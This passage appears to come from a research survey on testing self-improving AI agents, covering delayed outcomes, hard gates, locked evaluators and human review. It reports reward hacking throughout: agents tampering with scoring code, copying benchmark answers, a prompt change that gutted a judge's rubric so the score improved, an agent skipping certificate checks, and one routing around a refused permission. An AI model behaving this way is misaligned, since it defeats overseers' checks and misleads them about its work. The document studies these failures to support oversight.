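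Automatically counting later fixes to the same files would have greatly overstated how often agent-written changes needed repair. Of the agent-written changes that the researchers could follow for 30 days, 22.9% had a later fix that touched one of the same files. Only 4.5% had a fix that repaired the change itself, as judged by people and by a language model whose judgments were checked against theirs. An operator who rolled back changes whenever a later fix touched the same file would mostly be reacting to unrelated work.

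Outcomes this rare also require large samples. A developer comparing two versions of a coding agent would need roughly 2,600 merged changes from each to detect a difference between 2.34% and 3.68%, and would then need another month to observe them.

The evidence over longer periods is mixed. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 projects for up to 13 months. People and agents changed AI-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but they made corrective changes, including bug fixes and reversals, to AI-written code at a 46% higher rate. The extra corrective work was greater in projects that merged more changes without review. Both this study and *Who Finishes the Job?* compare agents with people, who may have received different tasks, and neither is a randomized comparison of two versions of the same agent.

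In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Kraishan counted follow-up changes over 90 days and found that no agent's code needed more than human code did. But projects reversed the changes of one agent, Devin, outright more often.

Conclusions about delayed outcomes can depend on how researchers measure them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines in many ways. When every line counted as independent evidence, people modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects. Only three analyses still showed this after the researchers accounted for single changes that can alter many lines in the same project, and randomly shuffled labels produced as many such results. Code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in most comparisons.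 The choice of method affected the size of that difference but rarely its direction.

Rahman and colleagues also re-ran Xia and Miller's design on their own data. They confirmed that overall maintenance didn't differ significantly, but whether AI-written code needed more corrective work depended on how they classified the reasons for each change. Keyword rules matched human readers' classifications poorly, while language models matched them about as well as two people's classifications match each other.

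The benefits office faces a similar problem if it assigns whole branches, instead of single cases, to each version. Cases in the same branch share staff and local conditions, so they are not independent. With 50 cases per branch and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the required sample roughly doubles (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98). The office should choose its unit of comparison, definition of a reversal and method of analysis before it sees any results. Otherwise it can pick, perhaps without noticing, the combination that favours the new version.

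### Overlapping changes

A weekly loop runs about 17 more rounds before the office learns how one change turned out. If later changes enter the new version during the test, the final comparison measures all the changes together, so a good change can hide a bad one.

Freezing both versions until the test ends avoids this but limits the office to its three changes a year. If two changes work independently, they can share one test. The office would divide 8,800 cases among four versions: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. This gives 4,400 cases with each change and 4,400 without it. But if the changes affect each other, the office needs about four times as many cases to detect an interaction of 3 points. A shared test also fails if one change can't run without the other, which is common when each round builds on the last.

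A long-running comparison group takes fewer resources. The office could keep a random tenth of its cases on January's version all year and compare it with whatever version is current. This would reveal a gradual decline across many accepted changes, like the one in the proof by Moser and colleagues, but not which change caused it. January's version would need every legal update the current one receives, or the comparison would also measure the effect of outdated rules.

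Removing a bad change is harder once later versions have built on it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the Hyperagents system, in which some test tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for. The part of the system that proposes changes responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tests. The office should therefore save each confirmed version in full, including its memory, so it can restart from one if needed. Restarting discards every change made since that version, including the good ones.

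### Harm during the wait

Testing a harmful change on real cases harms real claimants. The way the office divides its cases determines how many.

| Share of cases on the new version | Total cases needed | Months of intake | Fewer quick decisions that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24,500 | 2.5 | 70 |
| 50% | 8,800 | 0.9 | 130 |
| 90% | 24,500 | 2.5 | 660 |

Splitting cases evenly between the old and new versions gives the fastest answer. Starting with a tenth of cases on the new version does the least harm but takes longer, and keeping only a tenth on the old version is both slow and harmful if the change turns out badly.

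These figures cover only the cases in the test. About 30,000 more arrive during the 90-day wait. If the new version handles all of them, another 900 people miss out on a quick decision that lasts. Using the old version instead prevents further harm from a bad change but delays the benefits of a good one by three months. A cautious office would return to the old version while it waits, at least for changes that affect who gets paid.

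The office doesn't have to wait for the full result before stopping. Suppose a third of reversals arrive within 30 days. Reversed quick decisions would then already make up 2% of the old version's cases and 8% of the new version's, and about 240 cases per group would be enough to detect the difference. Checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, so the office needs a stricter threshold for each check. CAST's monitors used early results this way and stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial ahead of schedule.

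### Later measures are proxies too

In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed the step that asked new users to verify their email addresses. Simulated sign-ups rose, so the change counted as a gain. The judge model had rejected the change on the grounds that it would merely add unverified sign-ups. By the experiment's measure, this rejection was a mistake, but a company that wants genuine customers might well reject the change too.

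Waiting would not have solved this unless the company had counted something other than sign-ups, such as people who still used the service a month later. The survival of code has the same weakness, because developers may leave bad code alone when nobody uses it and may change good code to extend it.

Because the benefits office's 90-day measure misses wrongful refusals that nobody appeals, an agent could improve its result by writing refusals that are hard to understand or challenge. It could also gain from anything that delays appeals past the 90th day. The loop makes only three decisions a year, so it has few chances to select for such tricks, which is one advantage of a slow measure. But a trick can still appear by accident, or because a faster score happens to reward it. To check for this, the office could ask caseworkers to reread a random sample of unappealed refusals from both versions,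 without telling them which version wrote each one.

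## Hard gates

Some harms are too serious to trade against speed, and the benefits office can try to rule them out before a candidate handles a real case. Suppose the law requires a notice with every decision, giving the reasons and explaining how to appeal. The office could add this to its score as a weighted average:

S = 0.7 × (share of cases closed within 7 days) + 0.3 × (share of cases with the required notice).

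| | Closed within 7 days | Required notice | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60% | 99% | 0.717 |
| Candidate | 75% | 80% | 0.765 |

The candidate gains 0.105 for speed and loses 0.057 for missing legal notices, so it passes on the weighted score. Cases without legal notices would rise from 100 to 2,000 a month.

With a hard gate at 98%, the acceptance rule becomes

replace the incumbent a with the candidate c if S(c) > S(a) + δ and N(c) ≥ 0.98,

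where N is the share of cases with the notice. The candidate now fails, and no closing rate could make up for it.

### Limits and penalties

The office could instead give notices more weight. With any weight above 0.44, it would reject this candidate, but a version that closed 90% of cases with notices still at 80% would pass until the weight reached 0.61. At that weight, the office would also accept a version that raised notices from 99% to 100% but lowered the share of cases closed by 1.5 percentage points.

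Choosing the best option that stays within a limit is called constrained optimisation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should train neural networks this way when a requirement is non-negotiable, instead of adding a fixed penalty to the objective. In convex problems, where the trade-off has a simple bowed shape, some penalty gives the same answer as the limit. In other problems there may be no such penalty, as with these three versions of the benefits agent:

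| Version | Closed within 7 days | Required notice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% |
| B | 62% | 98% |
| C | 90% | 80% |

A gate at 98% rules out C and leaves B as the fastest version. No weighted average would rank B first, because B beats A only if the weight on notices is below 0.50 and beats C only if it is above 0.61.

A penalty also takes longer to set. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. A limit is also easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether the office meets 98%, and lowering that figure is a visible decision, while reducing a weight from 0.3 to 0.25 looks like routine tuning. Penalties still suit preferences, such as keeping letters short, where the office will accept a little less of one thing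 for more of another.

### What operators gate

Hard gates in improvement loops commonly cover five things:

- **The evaluator and its data.** A candidate must not change the scoring code, test cases or acceptance rule.
- **Tasks already solved.** A candidate must not lose more than a set amount of existing performance.
- **Permissions.** A candidate must not gain access to files, systems or tools outside an approved list.
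- **Spending.** A candidate must stay within a budget for money, computing time or model calls.
- **Rollback.** The operator must have a saved version to return to.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) combines most of these in one rule, which requires a minimum gain on held-out tasks, a minimum safety score, a limit on added risk, approved permissions, a complete record of the change's origin and a way to roll the change back. *ETA* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical environments, likewise lets the model propose an update but leaves promotion to the surrounding software. That software stores rollback information with each promoted version.

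Rollback restores an agent's software but doesn't reverse the effects of its actions. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that rollback cannot repair an object that a robot has crushed. The benefits office can likewise reinstall last month's agent, but it can't undo what a claimant did after receiving a wrong letter.

Checking for lost performance is harder than checking a file or a permission because, as with the airline agent's prompt changes, an average can hide the losses. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, studied this problem in agents that edit a document containing their own working instructions. Their gate runs both versions on the same tasks and accepts the candidate only if

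w > λℓ, p < α and ℓ/n ≤ τ.

Here w is the number of tasks that only the candidate solves, ℓ is the number that only the incumbent solves, and n is the total that the incumbent solves. The operator chooses λ, the number of fixed tasks needed to offset one broken task, and τ, the largest share of solved tasks that a change may break. The p-value comes from a version of the paired sign test described with REUSE, in which wins must make up more than λ/(1 + λ) of the tasks that only one version solves. With 10 wins and 2 losses, p is 0.02 for λ = 1 and 0.18 for λ = 2, so at α = 0.05 the candidate passes only when λ = 1.

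Accepting any change that raised the average score broke up to 42.8% of previously solved tasks. SAGE reduced this share in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and left it the same in the other.

### Three gates for a rewritten prompt

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes PROCTOR, a loop that rewrites prompts for agents that mostly review contracts. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the draft. None of the three models has tools. A separate orchestrator runs the tests and applies the changes, so no component both proposes a change and applies it.

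Each change has to pass three gates, in order of cost:

1. **Mechanical checks.** A change may add at most one example and normally no more than two edits to the instructions. It must not tell the agent to read files or run commands. The new prompt must still load and ask for the same form of output. These checks cost almost nothing, and the Teacher can't overrule them.
2. **The Teacher.** It judges whether the change will generalise, preserves the prompt's structure, is concise and makes sense in the agent's working environment. This takes roughly 10,000 tokens.
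3. **Re-evaluation.** The orchestrator applies the change, reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls. In one run with 100 cases, testing used about 45 million tokens, compared with 15,000 for diagnosing, drafting and grading.

The third gate accepts changes that bring no gain, and it relies on cases the proposer can study. If the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't, the loop only issues a warning. PROCTOR's gates therefore don't prevent overfitting by themselves.

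The paper reports 13 rejections over about 50 rounds. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others occurred because the models' instructions allowed three examples per change, but the mechanical check allowed only one.

The count also includes a change from an early prototype that replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, so the test program filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The defaults were closer to the reference ratings on average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the loop promoted this change and that only a human audit caught it. The change therefore shouldn't count as a success for the gates, though it is a good argument for the check on output format.

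#### Rewriting the judge's instructions

The developers had first tried to make the judge more reliable. They measured how often it gave the same rating as a reference on 54 software repositories. With the original instructions, the judge matched the reference 46.3% of the time. Four rewrites of the instructions tightened the definitions, capped scores for known defects or added verification steps, but the rate stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. It rose to 51.9% only when they kept the scoring guide unchanged and made the judge write its reasons before its score.

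The paper concludes that an operator should restrict what a judge can do instead of asking it to behave differently. The evidence is thin. The final change raised the number of matching repositories from 23 to 28, but each figure comes from a single run, and a model calibrated against human experts supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 repositories. Four unsuccessful rewrites of the instructions also don't show that better instructions could never help, though they explain why the developers didn't want the judge's approval to be final.

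### Separating the evaluator from the optimiser

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) reports the clearest measurements of a locked evaluator. Its agents worked on three machine learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and detecting sentiment in text. Each task's folder also held the scoring code and test data. A scripted attacker tried both evaluator tampering and data leakage, while ordinary agents were told only to improve the result.

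The researchers tried two protections. One calculated the score with an original copy of the code, kept outside the folder. The other blocked access to the test data during training.

| Protection | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Outside scoring code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
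| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both protections were needed against the scripted attacker. The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so external scoring code was enough protection against them.

The 50% figure needs careful interpretation because Atinafu and Cohen count any change to the scoring script as attempted tampering, whatever its purpose. They also used two designs of ordinary agent, and a rate of exactly one half could arise if one design always edited the script and the other never did. Both language models were small, so the figure isn't an estimate for current systems. The effect of the protection is more convincing, because a score calculated elsewhere doesn't depend on what the agent does to its own copy of the script.

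Outside scoring increased the median running time by about 25–31% for ordinary agents. The control runs produced no false alarms, but the control agent made no changes, so those runs don't show how often the detector would flag an honest edit.

The standard that the scoring code applies needs protection too. *L3M*, the Amazon runtime mentioned earlier, states many of its safety properties as theorems about its own code. A change that breaks one of these theorems won't compile, but a change that weakens the theorem itself will, and the result looks like a success. L3M therefore bars the optimiser from controlling the specification or the evaluation criteria, and requires separate permissions for them. Reviewers must judge each candidate against both, including any new assumptions in its proofs.

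The rest of the system uses the same separation. An agent can give permissions to agents it starts, but never to itself, and its budget for model calls can only come out of the budget of the agent that started it. When a person approves a build file, the approval applies to the file's exact contents, so any later edit cancels it.

*L3M* reports no measured gains from self-improvement under this rule, but it does measure how much tight permissions reduce performance. On 37 command-line tasks, an agent with general command-line access solved 41.7% within three attempts. An agent limited to tools whose effects L3M could undo or had bounded in advance solved 27.0%, which the paper describes as about two thirds of the unrestricted performance. Counting individual attempts, the restricted agent succeeded just over half as often as the unrestricted one (18 times versus 34).

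*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) also describes a gate that prevents the improver from editing the acceptance criteria. The gate's developers checked this rule and four others against all 72 possible combinations of inputs. This is strong evidence that the gate makes the right decision given its inputs, but it can't show that the inputs are accurate, for instance that a reported gain is real.

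### Whether the test requires the ability

A locked evaluator can still reward the wrong thing. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term protocol validity for a requirement on the whole testing procedure: a score supports a claim about an ability only if an agent needs that ability to succeed.

The audit covered 2,385 records of agents taking tests. For each suspicious event, a judge model looked for evidence that the test had exposed a shortcut, that the agent had used it, and that the grader had given credit for the result. The agent did not have to act deliberately, so an event would count if the grader gave full marks to an invalid answer, but not if the agent only opened a hidden file without using it.

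The audit found misleading scores in 67.0% of the records from Frontier Science, a set of research problems, mostly because agents had copied solutions from the source papers. It also found them in 24 of 36 records from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and optimisation tasks. No other group exceeded 21.7%, and five had none. The Frontier Science figure covers only the 494 of 960 runs that passed, so misleading passes made up about a third of all runs. Several other groups contained only records that already looked suspicious. On 53 human-labelled records, the judge found 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

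Shao and colleagues could compare scores obtained with and without a shortcut in five cases. The scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a 0-to-1 scale. These are examples of how bad the problem can get, not averages. The largest difference came from an empty submission that received full marks. A gate requiring a valid submission would have stopped it.

Many of the other shortcuts broke no rule. Agents searched the web or read files that the test left accessible, so a gate against forbidden actions would not have caught these shortcuts. The remedy is to change the test by removing answers that agents could find, storing evaluation files elsewhere and checking submissions before scoring them. Shao and colleagues also recommend a new audit whenever the agent changes, since a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. In an improvement loop, the agent changes every time the loop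 accepts a candidate.

### The case against gates

A gate covers only what someone thought to write down. The notice gate doesn't check whether decisions are correct, and PROCTOR's scan for unwanted instructions recognises only the phrasings on its list. An operator can avoid much of this problem for permissions by listing what is allowed and having the gate refuse everything else, but nobody can write a similar list of all good benefit decisions. PROCTOR partly makes up for gaps in its rules with impossible tasks like those under negative controls. A perfect score triggers an audit, even if nobody foresaw how the agent would get it.

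Another objection is that a gate sets only a minimum, so candidates will cluster just above it. If skipping notices saves time, the fastest version that passes will send them in 98% of cases rather than 99%. Missing notices would double from 100 to 200 a month, and the version would still pass. The office can set the threshold higher, or keep notices in the weighted score as well, so that a version still scores better for exceeding 98%.

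Crowding also makes measurement errors more important. If the office checks the gate on 200 cases, a version that sends notices 97% of the time would pass about 28% of the time, and the incumbent, at 99%, would fail about 5% of the time. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes gates that accept a candidate only when the lower confidence bound on its gain is above zero. The office could similarly require 95% confidence that the true notice rate is at least 98%. A trial of 600 cases would meet that standard with at most six notices missing. By the rule of three, a trial of 150 cases would meet it with none missing. Since notices are easy to count, the office could check every case in a trial.

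Other gates have no such easy fix. Most of PROCTOR's held-out sets contain four to eight cases, so a single case moves the result by 12 to 25 points, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* treats them only as a rough alarm. Its best evidence that a change generalised is a run in which the score rose 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, a similarity it considers unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case.

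Strict gates can also reject good changes. Suppose a gate allows no losses on 100 solved tasks, and the incumbent fails each of them 2% of the time by chance. An exact copy of the incumbent would pass only 13% of the time. Adding gates makes this worse. Ten independent gates that each wrongly reject 5% of good candidates would reject 40% of them overall. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that some required gains are even impossible to reach. For instance, an agent that already solves 95% of its tasks can't improve by 6 percentage points.

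*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) tolerates small losses, treating a change as unacceptable only if it lowers the true score by at least a margin ε. This lets more useful changes through, but small losses can add up over many rounds, as they can under any limit on the size of a single step. A fixed limit such as 98% doesn't drift this way, because it doesn't depend on the latest incumbent.

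Some evidence suggests that a stricter gate can also lead to a better agent. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, even though, for any given incumbent, it accepts only changes that the plain rule would also accept. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bad changes the plain rule accepts send the search in a poor direction. But they tuned the gate's settings on separate data, and a badly tuned gate might not do as well. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* summarises an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which accepting every revision made a robot agent worse within a few rounds. Requiring each new version to beat the current one raised the agent's success on held-out simulated tasks from 51% to 67%.

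These results are averages over many decisions, and a gate can still reject a change the office has good reason to want. Lowering the threshold to admit that change would also lower it for every later candidate, so the office needs a separate way for a person to grant an exception.

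## Escalation to people

The benefits office will sometimes want a change that one of its gates rejects, or doubt a change that passed them all. Escalation means stopping the loop in these cases and passing the decision to a person, who can accept the change, refuse it or order another test. Reviewers have limited time, so the office needs a way to choose which changes to send them.

### What triggers a review

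Five situations commonly call for a person.

| Trigger | Example in the benefits office | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Checks disagree | A candidate gains 6 points on the locked claims, but a judge model finds its letters confusing | Which check to believe, or which further test would settle it |
| An unusually large jump in score | The closing rate rises by 35 points in one round | Whether the agent improved or the test broke |
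| A change to the evaluator | The proposer suggests leaving reopened cases out of the score | Whether the new score still reflects what the office wants |
| An effect that is hard to reverse | A new version sends repayment demands | Whether the office could repair a mistake |
| A trade-off that the score can't settle | A small gain doubles the running cost | What the gain is worth |

*Infinity Machine* uses several of these triggers. It holds back any change to the agent that gains more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 until a person has looked at it. An evaluator that an agent proposes stays inactive until a person approves it, except in autonomous mode, where machine checks replace that approval. Those checks let through the sorting-network task with the reversed score. The human operator had made the same mistake on a chip-design task, but cancelled that run before any agent started work.

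*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and escalating irreversible, novel, high-impact or uncertain ones to people. Repeated refusals by an automated check can also trigger escalation. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier can block risky actions, and the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

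In *Infinity Machine*, the system wrote itself four pieces of advice after 16 runs, such as trying a restricted search for 60 seconds before spending much on it. With this advice, the agent ran more experiments and gained 0.017 on the tasks used for improvement, but cost 2.02 times as much. The gate automatically rejected the change because its limit was 1.5 times the original cost. The paper calls the choice between this small gain and the extra cost "a policy question for a human", since the answer depends on what else the operator could do with the money.

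The gain of 0.017 came from a single run and could also be chance, which more testing can settle. Both versions had perfect scores on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could not show a gain. Grading the change took 57 minutes and cost $8.22. The operator should therefore repeat the comparison before asking anyone what the gain is worth.

### When a review is worth its cost

The rule for when to hand a case to a person goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it needs to be more than 80% sure.

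Chow's rule assumes that whoever takes over the case gets it right. Later research on "learning to defer" allows for an expert who makes mistakes, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes Chow's rule as the special case of a perfect one. For an improvement loop, let p be the probability that a change is bad, r the chance that a review catches a bad change, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of a review. The loop should escalate when

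p × r × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (r × L).

Suppose a bad change takes the office 200 hours to fix, and a reviewer spends 4 hours on each change and catches 70% of the bad ones. Review then saves time on average if the chance that a change is bad exceeds 4/(0.7 × 200), or about 2.9%. If overload cuts the catch rate to 20%, this threshold rises to 10%. If a bad change would take 2,000 hours to fix, the threshold at the original catch rate is only 0.29%, so changes with effects that are hard to reverse deserve a review even when they look safe.

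This rule leaves out the good changes that reviewers refuse. Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of them, and each refusal costs the office 50 hours of savings. A review is then worthwhile only if

p × 0.7 × 200 > 4 + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 50,

which raises the threshold from 2.9% to 6.2%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes a similar allowance by assuming that some errors remain after review. If that remaining error rate is higher than the machine's own, even a free review makes matters worse.

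The office also has to estimate p. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that when language models decide for themselves when to hand over a task, any systematic bias in their confidence raises the expected cost. The office would be unwise to take p from the proposer, which may be overconfident about its own changes. It could instead count how often similar changes turned out badly, but three completed 90-day tests a year are too few to distinguish a 2% risk from a 5% one. So it will have to rely on rough judgement, treating the triggers as signs that p or L is high.

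The escalation rule itself can also lower the catch rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more cases arrive, so the best threshold depends on the workload. Suppose 100 candidates pass the office's other checks in a busy month. Twenty have a 12% chance of being bad, and the other 80 have a 3% chance. At a catch rate of 70%, the threshold is 2.9%, so the simple rule sends all 100 to the reviewer. But suppose this workload cuts the catch rate to 20%.

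| Changes reviewed | Catch rate | Bad changes caught, on average | Loss avoided | Time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 riskiest | 70% | 1.7 | 336 hours | 80 hours |
| All 100 | 20% | 1.0 | 192 hours | 400 hours |

Reviewing five times as many changes catches fewer bad ones and costs more than it saves. If review time is fixed, the office should start with the changes where a review saves the most, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves for a similar model. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that time spent on one item delays everything behind it in the queue, so a 4-hour review should count as more than 4 hours when other changes are waiting.

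### How well people review

Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, long before language models. *The Chancellor Trap* summarises two classic works. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues found that people often followed automated advice even when they had evidence against it. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey described how operators watch a system less closely when it rarely fails, which can be a reasonable way to divide their attention.

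Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

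Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk, and people usually spend only seconds on a permission request. The benefits office therefore can't use their catch rate to predict what a 4-hour review would catch.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most requests are probably safe, so the 97% doesn't prove that people were careless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that people consider a proposed plan more carefully than one command among hundreds.

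Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

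Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. They treat the fall in comments as evidence of less effort. But reviewers also have less to comment on when code improves, so better code could explain both the higher approval rate and the fewer comments.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who had heard of incidents with agents had 2.8 times the odds of approving actions this way (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8), after adjustment for how much they used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, but it gives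 little reason to expect warnings alone to make reviewers more careful.

#### Approval as another proxy

If the loop learns from reviewers' decisions, their approval becomes one more proxy score. For example, when Liang and colleagues trained shopping advisers on immediate ratings in 2025 (described under delayed outcomes), customers became more satisfied but the advice became less useful to them. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that language models tend to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong.

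A proposer can learn what a reviewer likes without any retraining. In PROCTOR, the prompt-rewriting loop described under hard gates, the drafting model gets up to three attempts, with the earlier objections of the grader, also a language model, kept in its context. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only be more tailored to the grader. A proposer could adapt to a human reviewer in the same way. The office could reduce this risk by sending each revised change to someone who had not seen the earlier version.

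Approvals are also a poor record of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. A self-improvement loop that treated those approvals as preferences would learn to request more of the actions that people approve when they are tired or rushed.

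### What a reviewer needs to see

*The Chancellor Trap* compares AI-assisted decisions with the paperwork of Ming-dynasty China. Secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document that reached the emperor. He could approve it with a stroke of his brush, but to reject it he had to work through the matter himself, so the secretaries' drafts often became the decisions. A reviewer who receives only a summary and a recommendation from the proposer is in much the same position.

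The approval requests that people see today are often less informative than a summary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user approval had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

For the change that makes the benefits agent decide sooner, the reviewer should receive four things:

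- the exact edit, together with what it changes in practice, such as how many documents the agent reads before it decides
- the results of every check, including failed runs, reruns and the number of rival candidates
- raw cases that someone other than the proposer picked at random
- the strongest case against the change, from a person or model that gains nothing if the office accepts it

A person who reads the raw cases can find a fault that the scores miss. Of 20 quick decisions picked at random from the new version, about six would later be overturned, compared with two for the old version. An experienced caseworker who read those 20 files might notice how little evidence supported the decisions, without waiting 90 days.

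*The Chancellor Trap* adds that reviewers need to know what the system left out. It proposes an "evidence bundle" listing the records the system used, those it found but excluded, and those it cut for length, with a reason for each. A reviewer could then notice, for example, that a new version of the benefits agent routinely drops medical letters. The paper also recommends that reviewers of high-stakes decisions write down their reasons before they approve, and that each proposal come with a critique and a recorded ruling on it. It doesn't test whether these measures improve decisions, and each one makes a review take longer.

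Operators can also read the agent's own notes, which takes little effort. In two of the four cases in *Infinity Machine* where agents exploited a lenient score, they described the exploit in their reports before the operator found it in the scores. Operators can't count on agents to disclose exploits, especially if the loop starts to reject changes because of what the notes reveal.

#### Why refusals belong on the record

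If a reviewer approves 50 changes in a row, the record looks the same whether the changes were good or the reviewer never read them. *The Chancellor Trap* therefore proposes that the people who control releases prove their independence with a record of decisions that includes releases they delayed or blocked.

The paper's own data show how hard it is to interpret a clean record. Across ten countries from 2016 to 2024, governments with more digital services were less likely to have a publicly recorded AI failure in a given year. They may have had fewer failures or dealt with them out of public view. The paper acknowledges that the public record can't show which is true.

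A record of refusals also helps the office recognise a rejected idea when it is resubmitted. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route. A proposer could likewise resubmit a refused change in different words. If the record gives the reason for each refusal, the next reviewer can check whether the new version fixes the problem. When several refusals have the same reason, the office can turn that reason into a hard gate so that reviewers don't have to keep repeating the refusal.

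Refusals alone don't prove that a reviewer is careful, because anyone can refuse a few changes at random. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known-bad cases among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. This test is a positive control for people and measures the r in the cost rule. If the office plants 20 bad changes and reviewers catch 14, the best estimate of r is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The review threshold would then lie between 2.3% and 4.4%. The office should also plant some known-good changes, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect result.

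### Judgement or formality

Supporters of human review argue that only people can judge what the institution's goals should be. Held-out tasks, controls and gates apply standards that someone chose earlier. They cannot determine whether the benefits office should worry more about wrongful refusals or wrongful payments, or whether a faster decision is worth a less personal letter. *The Chancellor Trap* recommends that institutions protect the time this judgement takes, even though doing so slows them down.

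Critics reply that people can't exercise judgement at the speed of an automated loop. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* questioned whether human approval works as a safeguard at all, in response to an earlier Anthropic figure that 93% of permission requests were approved. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that better AI doesn't remove the problem. If the number of proposals triples while the error rate halves, harmful approvals still rise by half. Errors also become a smaller share of proposals, and human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. Having another AI do the checking only postpones the problem, because an accountable person must eventually check that AI's work.

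Most of the critics' evidence comes from frequent, small requests with little context. It is strong evidence against asking a person to approve every step, but weaker evidence against a few well-prepared reviews a month. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its own results favoured the classifier.

A few reviews a month will help only if the triggers select the right changes. The benefits agent's hasty decisions might not trigger a review, because the public and locked scores agree, the evaluator is unchanged, the running cost is no higher, and claimants can appeal. The 15-point gain is only half the jump that *Infinity Machine* would hold for review. The office should therefore also review a random sample of the changes that triggered nothing. Many of these reviews would not be justified under the cost rule, but only they can show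 how often the triggers miss a bad change.

If reviewers still can't keep up, the office can slow the loop down by running fewer rounds or by combining related edits into one candidate, though a combined change is harder to judge. Improvements would arrive later, but reviewers would have time to read what they approve.
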